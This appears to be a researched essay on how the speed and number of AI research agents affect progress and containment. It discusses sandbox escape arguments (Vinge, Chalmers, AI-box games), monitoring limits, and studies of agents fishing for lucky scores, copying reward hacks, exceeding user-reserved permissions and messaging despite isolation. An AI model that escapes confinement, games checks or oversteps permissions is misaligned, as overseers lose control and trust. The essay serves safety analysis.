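In 2025 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with help from the forecaster Eli Lifland, tried to estimate the effect of speed and numbers by imagining what would happen without them. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes three companies with the same total amount of computing for their experiments.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
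|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | All at today's median for a leading AI company | A normal mixture | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is an AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI systems have taken over the research. It runs 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed, so each copy experiences 50 years of subjective time in one calendar year. The table lists fewer chips for AutomatedCorp only because it has longer to use them.

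Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week, however many chips it had. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would make at least ten times as much progress as SlowCorp. AutomatedCorp has about the same advantage over NormalCorp as NormalCorp has over SlowCorp, so anyone who accepts that guess should expect a similar jump from automation. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make 20 times as much progress as NormalCorp.

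The comparison already allows for large losses from adding people. AutomatedCorp's staff is 50 times NormalCorp's, while NormalCorp's is only 5 times SlowCorp's. This roughly corresponds to a λ of 0.7 for the smaller increase and 0.3 for the larger one, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both about 3. With 50 times the speed as well, the formula *s* × *N*^λ would give AutomatedCorp about 160 times NormalCorp's output. Greenblatt's figure of 20 is far lower, presumably because the computing available for experiments has not grown.

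One objection is that companies have adapted to the staff and chips they have, so losing most of them would hurt more than gaining many more would help. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the wheat, but a hundred times the usual water would not produce much more of it. Greenblatt answered that AI research has absorbed a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing since 2012, so there is no sign that it works only within a narrow range. A commenter on the same post objected that total computing is the wrong measure, because progress depends on experiments close to the size of the largest models, and companies can run only a few of those at a time. It is hard to see how researchers could have learned to train reasoning models by experimenting on models too weak to reason. Greenblatt replied that the copies could settle for a smaller model and improve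 it very quickly.

I think the thought experiment makes it hard to believe that a lot of extra speed would achieve almost nothing. The figure of 20 is much less well supported. If it is about right, Greenblatt thinks it would be hard to avoid at least three years' worth of AI progress in one year, so a smarter successor would arrive well within the company's two-year plan. AutomatedCorp's copies are also much more capable than AI systems near human level, and Greenblatt assumes that somebody has solved the problem of the copies all thinking alike.

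### What copies share

Every copy of a model has the same skills from the moment it starts and doesn't quit, whereas a new employee at a human company needs months to become useful and takes that experience with them when they leave. *Superintelligence 5* adds that engineers can edit digital minds, that some kinds of AI could share memories, and that duplicates may well have the same goals. Greenblatt's factor of 50 already includes some of these advantages. A factor of three comes from working around the clock, and some of the rest comes from better coordination, so the copies' underlying thinking speed is at most about 17 times a person's. Some commercial models already write at about that speed.

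The copies also have the same blind spots. In a human team, one person's mistake often looks wrong to somebody who trained elsewhere, but a second copy is likely to find it as convincing as the first did. Statisticians have a formula for the simplest case, in which the members of a group each estimate a quantity and take the average. If their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), *N* estimates are only as good as this many independent ones:

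*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent estimators, and a million copies are still worth about ten.

*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar result in a contest to train a small image-recognition program as quickly as possible. Every run of two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, shortened the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Most of their gains came from this one change, and another hundred runs would probably have made the same change. Claude Fable, a newer model, introduced new ideas, but this new ability came from a better model rather than from more copies.

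Numbers help much more when a single success is enough. If one attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, and five thousand have a chance of more than 99 percent. From outside, a group that reliably solves problems its members almost never solve alone is hard to tell from a cleverer system. But this works only if somebody can recognize the successful attempt and each attempt has some chance of success. If the model lacks an idea that the problem needs, all five thousand attempts will fail.

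### Answers that a machine can check

Mathematics is close to the ideal case because a computer can check a formal proof. The largest test so far concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of seven problems with a $1 million prize each. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that such a fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it.

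OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents found the proof. On September 1, after hearing rumors that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, the company set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. It asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they sometimes don't, so it did not have to guess which was true. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had the proof. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

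Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours comes to 880,000 agent-hours, though the true figure is probably lower because some agents joined partway through. They produced about 130 billion tokens. A person thinking in words at Epoch AI's rate would need about 1,800 working years to produce that many. The Euler problem took around 5,000 agent-hours, less than a hundredth as many.

The proof is a new ability by any reasonable standard, since nobody had managed it before. It is much less clear that using many agents made the difference. OpenAI used a new internal model that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model at the time, and switched to a further trained version during the effort. It reported no attempt with a single agent, or with 10,000 copies of an older model, so we have nothing to compare the result with. People also chose which problem to focus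 on and which ideas to share.

The agents also had a good starting point. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, their proof relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to build an infinite-speed solution by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved ones. The mathematicians' method still needed an outside force that was not smooth, and removing that defect was the remaining step.

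Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same step with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. By August 22, they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. Quanta reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from this work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. The company cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it considers this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work.

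Quanta Magazine adds that the pair said they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of the Navier–Stokes problem. Two mathematicians directing AI models had thus made substantial progress. Most likely, a better model and a promising method made OpenAI's proof possible, and the 10,000 agents mostly sped it up.

Searching DNA databases for unusual enzymes would be a simpler case. The job divides almost perfectly because each agent can search its own part of a database without waiting for the others, so a thousand agents could finish in a day what would take one agent almost three years. If one agent working alone would have recognized the same enzyme, the find would be evidence of a lot of work done quickly, not of a new kind of ability.

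### Work that needs judgment

AI agents have done much worse at problems where it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with a human one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, from a recent paper that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after adjusting for how slowly it ran. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

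Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance improve their scores, and their reasoning showed that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. When the check is unreliable, making more attempts raises the best score even if the method does nothing. If scores vary at random, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Running more copies of the models would therefore have produced higher scores by chance, without a better method.

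Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still did not match it. The difficulty therefore lay both in having the idea and in making it work once it was known.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and chip time for experiments, and it could delegate work to other agents. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

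The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the collaborators the researchers had surveyed beforehand. But the agents failed at deciding what was worth doing. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, often for the same faults that human experts later found, the agents mostly added caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and an extra day did not rescue either paper. More of the same effort seems unlikely to have helped.

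Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were grading. A second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, but stronger models have appeared since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Progress is uneven even within one company. OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of its multi-hour research tasks unaided but fail 75 percent of the complex coding tasks in the software that runs its models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

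Unfortunately for containment, escaping a sandbox is more like finding a proof than writing a research paper. Many copies can look for flaws in different parts of the software at the same time, and a copy needs no scientific taste to tell whether its attempt to reach a forbidden file worked. A company whose five thousand assistants write mediocre papers could still have good reason to worry about what they might find in its own systems.

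## Why would faster thinking make an AI harder to confine?

A confined system that thinks faster gets more done between checks, and some writers have concluded that no amount of care could contain such a system for long. Their argument is strongest at speeds far beyond those of 2026, and it assumes that the operators leave the system running.

### The prisoner and the slow keepers

Vinge made the argument in 1993 with a thought experiment. A prisoner sits in a locked house with a limited data connection to the masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years, by the prisoner's own clock, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally" open the door. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

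1. The prisoner is about as clever as the keepers and thinks a million times faster.
2. The prisoner can send the keepers messages, because they want its help.
3. The prisoner would leave if it could.
4. With years to think, the prisoner can find advice that looks helpful and would set it free.
5. The keepers follow the advice without noticing where it leads.
6. The keepers let the prisoner go on thinking for as long as it needs.

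If all six premises are true, the prisoner eventually gets out. Vinge stated the premises about speed, the connection and finding the advice, but left the other three unstated.

In another version of the text, Vinge wrote "a way to escape" in place of "helpful advice". This claim is broader because it includes escapes that don't require the keepers to follow any advice. An AI system might, for example, exploit a flaw in the software of its sandbox.

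Alignment researchers hope to make the third premise false by building systems that don't want to leave. That would help a great deal, but a system that doesn't care about freedom can still get out. If an agent's assigned job seems to need a file outside the sandbox, the agent has a reason to leave until the job ends.

### A million times faster, or fifty

Subjective time shows how much the argument depends on Vinge's number.

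| Time outside | At 50 times human speed | At a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes, to read a short message | 1 hour 40 minutes | 3.8 years |
| 1 hour, for lunch | 2 days | 114 years |
| A night, from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. | 33 days | 1,800 years |
| 1 day | 50 days | 2,700 years |
| A weekend, from Friday 5 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m. | 133 days | 7,300 years |
| 2 years | 100 years | 2 million years |

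A confined AI that thinks a million times faster than a human has the equivalent of years to prepare for every sentence its operators type. At 50 times human speed, an assistant left alone over a weekend has the equivalent of more than four months to itself before the research company's engineers return, which is still a concern. At about seven times human speed, which is ordinary for a large model in 2026, it has the equivalent of less than three weeks.

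Vinge thought that a sped-up human mind would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". At a million times human speed, three weeks is more than 57,000 years of thinking. This limit would help the keepers of a slower system much less. If a mind starts to repeat itself after three thousand years, as Vinge guessed elsewhere, a system running at 50 times human speed would take sixty years of outside time to reach that point.

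Suppose an AI needs ten years of thinking at human speed to find a way out of its sandbox. If it thinks a million times faster, just over five minutes pass outside, and the sandbox hasn't changed. At 50 times human speed, the same plan takes 73 days. By then the keepers have probably updated the sandbox's software, and they may have fixed the flaw that the plan relied on.

The fourth premise, that enough thinking will produce the advice, also has a weakness at any speed, because thinking doesn't give the prisoner new information about the keepers. Suppose an engineer exchanges twenty messages with the assistant in an eight-hour day. Between messages, the assistant has about 20 hours of subjective time at a multiplier of 50 and about 45 years at a multiplier of a million. Either way, it gets only twenty replies a day from which to learn what the engineer will believe. Sandberg argues more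 generally that fast computation doesn't remove the need to wait for information, and that a decision made early rests on less information.

The assistant has already read a great deal about people, and most writers would produce a more persuasive email if they had 20 hours for each one. But persuading somebody depends partly on seeing how they react, and people react at human speed.

Searching software for flaws involves hardly any waiting, so the assistant can use nearly all of its 50-fold speedup. At realistic speeds, the broader version of Vinge's argument, in which the prisoner finds its own way out, therefore holds up better than the version in which it relies on giving advice.

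### When the controller is too slow

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the same difficulty for controllers in general. Any controller has to notice a change, work out a response and carry it out. If the process speeds up and the controller doesn't, the controller responds to conditions that no longer exist. Someone who steers a boat with slow reactions, for example, turns too far one way and then too far the other. Past a certain point the controller loses track completely, and Sandberg warns that it can then suddenly become worse than useless. The difficulty depends on the ratio between the two speeds, so it stays the same if both increase equally.

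Sandberg expects that ratio to grow because computers keep getting faster and people do not. He uses "cybernetic gaps" to mean differences in speed between computation and whatever controls it, and "ethical gaps" to mean differences in speed between computation and the human world. Ethical gaps make it hard for people to set a fast system's goals in time.

A manager who checks an employee's work once a day leaves eight hours of work unsupervised. To limit a system 50 times as fast to the same amount of unsupervised work, the manager would have to check about every ten minutes. At a million times human speed, the checks would have to come every 29 thousandths of a second, which is shorter than a blink.

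People working in shifts could check on the AI every ten minutes. But at Epoch AI's rate for human thinking, eight hours of thought come to about 180,000 words, which take more than twelve hours to read. A manager who made every check on time could still read only a small sample.

Empires had a similar problem. As Sandberg points out, an empire cannot hold a province that can raise an army before the capital's troops arrive. Empires could address this by giving local governors the power to respond immediately. The equivalent for a fast AI system is an automatic monitor that can stop it without waiting for human approval.

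Stock exchanges already use automatic circuit breakers, which halt trading when the market meets a preset condition. Sandberg worries that such breakers may let through anything their conditions don't cover and create a false sense of security. A rule that halts the research assistant whenever it tries to open a forbidden file won't catch a harmful suggestion in its report. If the company broadens the rule, it gets false alarms, which people soon learn to ignore.

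AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* applies the same reasoning to society as a whole ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It compares the problem to stopping a car, which travels some distance before the driver reacts and some more while the brakes work. Better brakes don't help if the driver has no time to press them. AI Impacts also lists objections, including that AI will probably speed up the detection of danger as well as the danger itself. The keepers of a confined system can therefore use one fast program to monitor another, but they have to decide how far to trust the monitor. That is easier if the monitor is simple enough for them to understand.

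### The trouble with useful answers

The operators could make the second premise false by never reading anything the AI sends. That would be safe if the confinement had no other weaknesses, but they would then have no reason to keep the system.

In 2010 David Chalmers considered a way around this, the "leakproof" singularity. People would build AI systems inside a simulated world that nothing could leave, study them there, and release them only if they proved benign. Chalmers conceded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because anyone who observes the system already receives information from it. A system that knows about its observers can try to persuade them to let it out, for example by describing all the diseases it would cure.

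The designers would therefore have to keep information from getting in as well. They could not talk to the system or let it read anything people had written. They would even have to avoid quirks in the simulated world that might suggest somebody had designed it. Developers already break these conditions when they train today's language models on human writing.

Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed. He was more hopeful about earlier, weaker systems, and thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people could observe them safely. A system near human level belongs in this second group, although Chalmers did not have in mind one trained on much of the internet.

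In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined a less strict arrangement in which an AI system, called an oracle, only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous. It could, for example, give answers that serve its own purposes.

The keepers can make the answers very short. A yes or a no carries one bit of information, while a 500-word report carries something like 3,000 bits. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one drug out of 1,024 for testing, but nobody could fit the plans for a machine into ten bits. Extra speed doesn't help the oracle get around this limit, because it still has to answer yes or no however much thinking it has done.

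Even a one-bit answer can be enough for an AI to escape, depending on the question. If engineers ask whether a software update is safe to install on the sandbox, a wrong "yes" could let the AI out. The length of an answer therefore matters less than how people use it and whether they can check it first.

The main way to make the fifth premise false is for the keepers to check the assistant's output rather than simply follow its advice. Checking works very well for some kinds of output. A company can accept a computer-checked proof from a system it doesn't trust. But it has no such check for a research plan, and reading 40,000 lines of new code properly could take an engineer weeks. The faster the assistant works, the more unchecked output piles up, and the more tempting it becomes to skip the checking.

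Bostrom suggested asking several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only if all of them agreed. Copies of a single model would be a poor choice for this, since they share the same blind spots.

### Two hours with a gatekeeper

Some people reject the fifth premise simply because they cannot imagine anything a machine could write that would make them let it out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, offered to test this by playing the machine in a private text chat of at least two hours, with a volunteer as the gatekeeper. He played two games, and both gatekeepers let him out, although he would have paid the first $10 and the second $20 for refusing to the end.

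Yudkowsky later played three more games for much larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. The gatekeeper who gave in had tried to ignore the money, and afterward doubted that anyone could win against a person with a real reason to hold out. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that another player, Tuxedage, won one game, then played two more to find out whether the win had been luck, and lost both.

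These results are weak evidence for any general claim. Three wins in five games are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, and the players were volunteers from a small community that already took the idea seriously. The rules also forbid either player to reveal what they wrote unless both agree, so nobody else can study what worked. Yudkowsky describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

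The games also don't test Vinge's argument. In Vinge's story, the keepers follow some advice and free the prisoner by accident. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI wins only if the gatekeeper releases it voluntarily and knowingly, so a gatekeeper who accepts a dangerous blueprint has not lost. On the other hand, the rules take away most of what real keepers could do. The person playing the AI decides how every test of its claims turns out. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The gatekeeper also has no colleagues to consult.

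In Yudkowsky's AI-box games, an ordinary person typing at ordinary speed played the AI and sometimes persuaded another person to release it within hours. Yudkowsky was arguing about a mind far beyond any human one, but the results are also relevant to systems near human level because the player had no speed advantage. A company should assume that a persuasive assistant could do the same to some of its staff, and should make sure that no employee can release the assistant alone, as banks do with vaults. Yudkowsky suggested future games with a committee of gatekeepers, which would come closer to testing such an arrangement.

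### What no program can decide

A different argument against containment is mathematical. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would cause harm. They concluded that a superintelligence cannot be contained, at least by a method that depends on deciding this.

The proof builds on Turing's 1936 result that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any program that only does arithmetic, we could build a new program that runs the arithmetic and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm only if the arithmetic eventually stopped, so checking it for harm would also show whether the arithmetic stops. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so a perfect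 harm checker cannot exist.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to a single procedure that must be right about every program. People can still be right about a particular program. Anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops will do no harm, and engineers have proved much more substantial things about real software.

An imperfect checker can also be useful if its only mistakes are rejecting harmless programs. If it rejects every program it can't understand, it will make many such mistakes, but it won't let anything dangerous through.

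Most containment doesn't depend on predicting a program's behavior. A computer without a network connection stays off the internet whatever program it runs, as long as nobody has overlooked another route. Time limits also help, because a program is certain to stop if the operator cuts the power after an hour.

The theorem also holds regardless of a program's speed or intelligence. Companies run slow, stupid programs every day without a general procedure for deciding whether they are safe. But the theorem does give a good reason to distrust anyone selling a perfect automatic checker.

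### Keepers can stop the clock

The sixth premise is the most serious weakness in Vinge's argument. Unlike the jailer of a human prisoner, the operator of an AI system can stop it from thinking overnight. The operator also chooses the speed multiplier, within the limits of the hardware.

If the operator runs the system only part of the time, its average speed is its multiplier times the share of time it runs. A system with a multiplier of 50 that runs for one hour in every 50 gets no more subjective time than a person. The operator would have 49 hours to review each hour of output. Even Vinge's prisoner would be manageable if its keepers could switch it on for less than a tenth of a second a day.

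Running the research assistants only during a 40-hour working week is less drastic, but it still cuts their thinking time by about three-quarters. At 50 times human speed, two years then give them 24 years of subjective time rather than 100. They also never run unsupervised over a weekend.

Unlike Vinge's prisoner, today's agents don't automatically keep planning while they wait for a reply. A language model computes only when the software around it runs it to produce the next token, so an agent waiting two hours for a test to finish may do no thinking in that time. An operator can choose to give the agent other work during the wait.

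The company can also reset the assistant, which no jailer can do to a prisoner. Suppose it starts a fresh copy for every two-hour job. Each copy gets at most 100 hours of subjective time before it ends, and the next one starts with no memory of any plan. To carry a plan from one job to the next, a copy would have to leave notes somewhere, and the company can look for them. The company can also put a saved copy in the same tempting situation a hundred times, with small variations, and see what it does, which would help the company judge how far to trust the assistant.

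Rationing tokens works less well, because the operator has to set the limit for each job high enough for difficult ones. GPT-5's token use varied about tenfold among software tasks that took a person an hour, so an assistant given an easy job could use most of its allowance for something else.

Chalmers favored slowing systems down for a different reason. He argued that switching off all the systems in the simulated world would be a form of genocide if they were conscious, but that people could still turn down the simulation's clock speed while they worked on something better.

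These methods work only if the controls are out of the system's reach and somebody uses them in time. How quickly people can stop a real system is a separate question. A pause also can't undo what has already happened. If an engineer installed a bad piece of code on Tuesday, it is still there after the company pauses the assistant on Wednesday. But within those limits, the operator decides how much subjective time the system gets, so speed makes a system hard to confine mainly when the operator wants it to run fast.

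### What it costs to go slowly

Operators usually want their systems to run fast because they are paying for the work. A company that limits its AI assistants to the amount of thinking a person could do gives up the advantage of their speed, and its rivals may run similar systems day and night.

Vinge thought that if the rules built into a machine's mind were strict enough to be safe, the machine would be clearly inferior to unrestricted versions, and competition would favor the more dangerous machines. His argument applies equally to speed limits. He also thought that laws against the more dangerous machines would merely ensure that somebody else got them first.

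Sandberg gives some evidence of how strong the pressure to be fast can be. Financial traders cut their delays from seconds around 2000 to a few milliseconds by 2010. By one estimate he cites, a one-millisecond advantage was worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. He also describes a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. In the model, when safety work slows teams down, they tend to build something unsafe, and the danger increases if they can see each other's progress.

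However, slowing the assistant down delays some jobs much more than others. The ten-hour job from the earlier example, which includes a two-hour wait for a test program, takes the assistant 2.16 hours at 50 times human speed and 2.8 hours at ten times. The slower speed delays the job by 38 minutes and cuts the assistant's subjective time per hour by a factor of five. Pausing the assistant while the test program runs causes no delay, unless the company had other work for it.

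Slowing the assistant from 50 to 10 times human speed makes a job that is 99 percent thinking take almost four times as long. Searching software for flaws is this kind of job, so the company has the strongest commercial reason to allow high speed in work that uses the same skills as escaping a sandbox.

A company would lose less by obeying a speed limit if its rivals had to obey it too. Sandberg thinks governments can impose such limits, and gives the example of mandatory delays on stock exchanges to prevent high-frequency trading. Delays are easier to enforce on an exchange because all the trades pass through its own computers, whereas AI companies run their systems in their own data centers, often in different countries. A limit on speed alone would also let a company use the same chips to run more copies of its AI, each within the limit.

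## Why do many copies make supervision and steering harder?

A company that slows down its AI research assistants can keep up its output by running more copies. Each copy is then easier to watch, but the staff have more of them to supervise. A failure that almost never happens in one copy will probably happen somewhere among thousands. Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same way, can pick up bad habits from one another's work, and together write far more than people can read.

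### Rare failures become likely

Suppose each run of the assistant has a small probability *p* of a serious failure, such as wiping a shared database. The chance that a run goes well is 1 − *p*. If the runs fail independently of one another, the chance that *N* runs all go well is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and the company does a million runs, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent. The average number of failures is the chance of failure per run times the number of runs, which here is one.

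A person who does four two-hour jobs a day, 300 days a year, would need more than 800 years to do a million jobs. Five thousand AI assistants working around the clock, each starting a new job every two hours, would need about 17 days.

| Time | Runs | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60,000 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 1 week | 420,000 | 0.42 | 34% |
| 30 days | 1.8 million | 1.8 | 83% |
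| 2 years | 44 million | 44 | Almost 100% |

To keep the chance of any failure over two years to 1 percent, the company would need a failure rate of about one in 4.4 billion.

Ordinary testing cannot come close to showing that. If the company tests 10,000 runs and sees no failure, it can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below three in 10,000, because a rate that high would still produce a clean test 5 percent of the time. At that rate, the assistants would fail 18 times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models with similar scores on safety tests can differ about tenfold in how many failures to expect under heavy use.

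Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce a failure, rather than counting failures. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests, so they can extrapolate to up to a thousand times more requests than they tested. A test of 10,000 requests might therefore give some warning of failures among ten million, provided that the real requests resemble the test requests.

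The formula counts failures but ignores how severe they are. A bank with 50,000 clerks expects some of them to steal every year, and it survives because no clerk can empty the vault. The company can tolerate 44 failures in two years if each one ruins only the files in one copy's sandbox. It needs to make sure that no single copy can cause more harm than the company could tolerate.

### Copies with the same flaws

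The calculation treats runs as independent, but copies of one model are too alike for that. Suppose each of the 5,000 assistants has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, at least one fails on about four days out of ten, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in five billion. Now suppose they all fail under the same conditions, for example when a particular error message appears in a system they share. Failures then occur on only one day in 10,000, but all 5,000 assistants fail on that day. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. Over two years, the company has about a 7 percent chance of having such a day.

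Shared flaws therefore make failures less frequent than the formula predicts, but much larger. Real copies fall between the two extremes because they work on different jobs and see different text.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls agents "low variance". When 30 agents running the same model began building a game together, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents had to share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run they sent 2.4 million and got 117 accepted. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but a whole group doing it made the system nearly useless. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and run different models, but the research company's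 assistants would share the same background and model.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the concern that agents at an AI company often work in the same body of code. A single feature of that code could make many of them misbehave at once, even if none has a hidden aim that it carries from job to job. Evidence that the model has no such aim would then offer little reassurance.

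On the other hand, the company learns more from each failure, because a flaw in one copy is probably in all of them. A bank learns little about its other clerks when one steals. Retraining the model can also fix every copy. The danger is greatest when nobody notices a shared flaw before it causes harm.

### Cheating that spreads

Copies that start out behaving well can also change one another's behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments (the design and analysis were fixed in advance) with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code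 pass the faulty test.

Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when this file was still empty, 33 percent of them cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Ninety-four percent of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat listed as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

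Agents probably treat the acceptance of earlier cheats partly as permission to cheat. In one experiment, cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent when one line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. It probably stayed that high because the file also showed agents a method that worked. When an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated.

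Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating if they came early. In teams with one cheater whose work had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. In another experiment, 82 percent still cheated after a warning if the cheat had already passed the check.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors and one planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments because Vaid chose which agents would neighbor the planted cheater, but not which would neighbor other cheaters. Some problems may have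 tempted everyone in a network to cheat, whatever their neighbors did.

The study shows that a model can behave well alone and badly among other agents, but not that most models do. About 80 percent of the agents ran a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so neither company can assume that its models are immune. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. An agent that copies a trick for passing a test might still refuse to copy an escape from a sandbox.

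The habit also weakened when a new agent took over. In a single conversation, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those who had begun with an empty file. When the new agent had only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. A company that starts a new copy for each job would probably get much of this protection, as long as it controls what the copies can read. Such control is not easy to guarantee. Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026.

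### Steering through a chain of agents

A researcher with five thousand assistants cannot brief them one by one. The usual solution is to brief one agent, which divides up the job and briefs the others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how much of the researcher's intent is lost along the way. If each handoff loses a share ε (epsilon) of what remains, the total loss after *k* handoffs is 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. At 3 percent per handoff, 14 percent is lost after five handoffs and 26 percent after ten.

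The 3 percent is an assumption, and measurements show a different pattern. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter with a fax tool available but no permission to send anything. Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4 percent of tasks, groups of equals in 0.7 percent, and groups organized under supervising agents in 11.7 percent. Among the supervised groups, the rate was 2.7 percent with one level of supervisors and 19.8 percent with three.

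In deep hierarchies, more than 70 percent of the losses of the user's limits happened at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the job, rather than gradually across all the handoffs. Further levels mostly added agents that could break a limit nobody had told them about. The number of agents alone did little harm, since groups of eight agents of equal rank did no worse than groups of two.

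Companies still have good reasons to use supervisors. Groups with a supervisor finished 97 percent of the tasks, compared with 86 percent for groups of equals, and putting a strong model in charge of cheap ones saves money. When GPT-5.6 Sol led other copies of itself, the lead often dropped the user's limits, but the group overstepped in only 1 percent of tasks because the workers were cautious. When the workers were a weaker model, groups with the same lead overstepped in 25 percent. Xu and colleagues found that checking each action against the user's original request reduced the violations with little loss of finished work. When the agents instead passed written permissions down the chain, they made the permissions so narrow that the system blocked up to 54.5 percent of the steps the job required.

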